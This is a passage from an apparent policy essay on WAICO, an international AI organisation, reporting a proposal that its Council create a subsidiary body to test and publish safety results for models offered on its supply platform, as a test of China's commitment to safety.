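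Blablová also thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging better testing, since some leading Chinese models have weak safeguards. The agreement allows the Council to set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create one to test every model offered through the supply platform, in the languages WAICO's members speak, and publish the results. This would give members some of what the Group of 77 asked for and some of what Wiaterek and colleagues recommend. Chinese companies would have to submit their models, and some would probably fail, so such a proposal would show whether China was willing to lose sales for the sake of safety.
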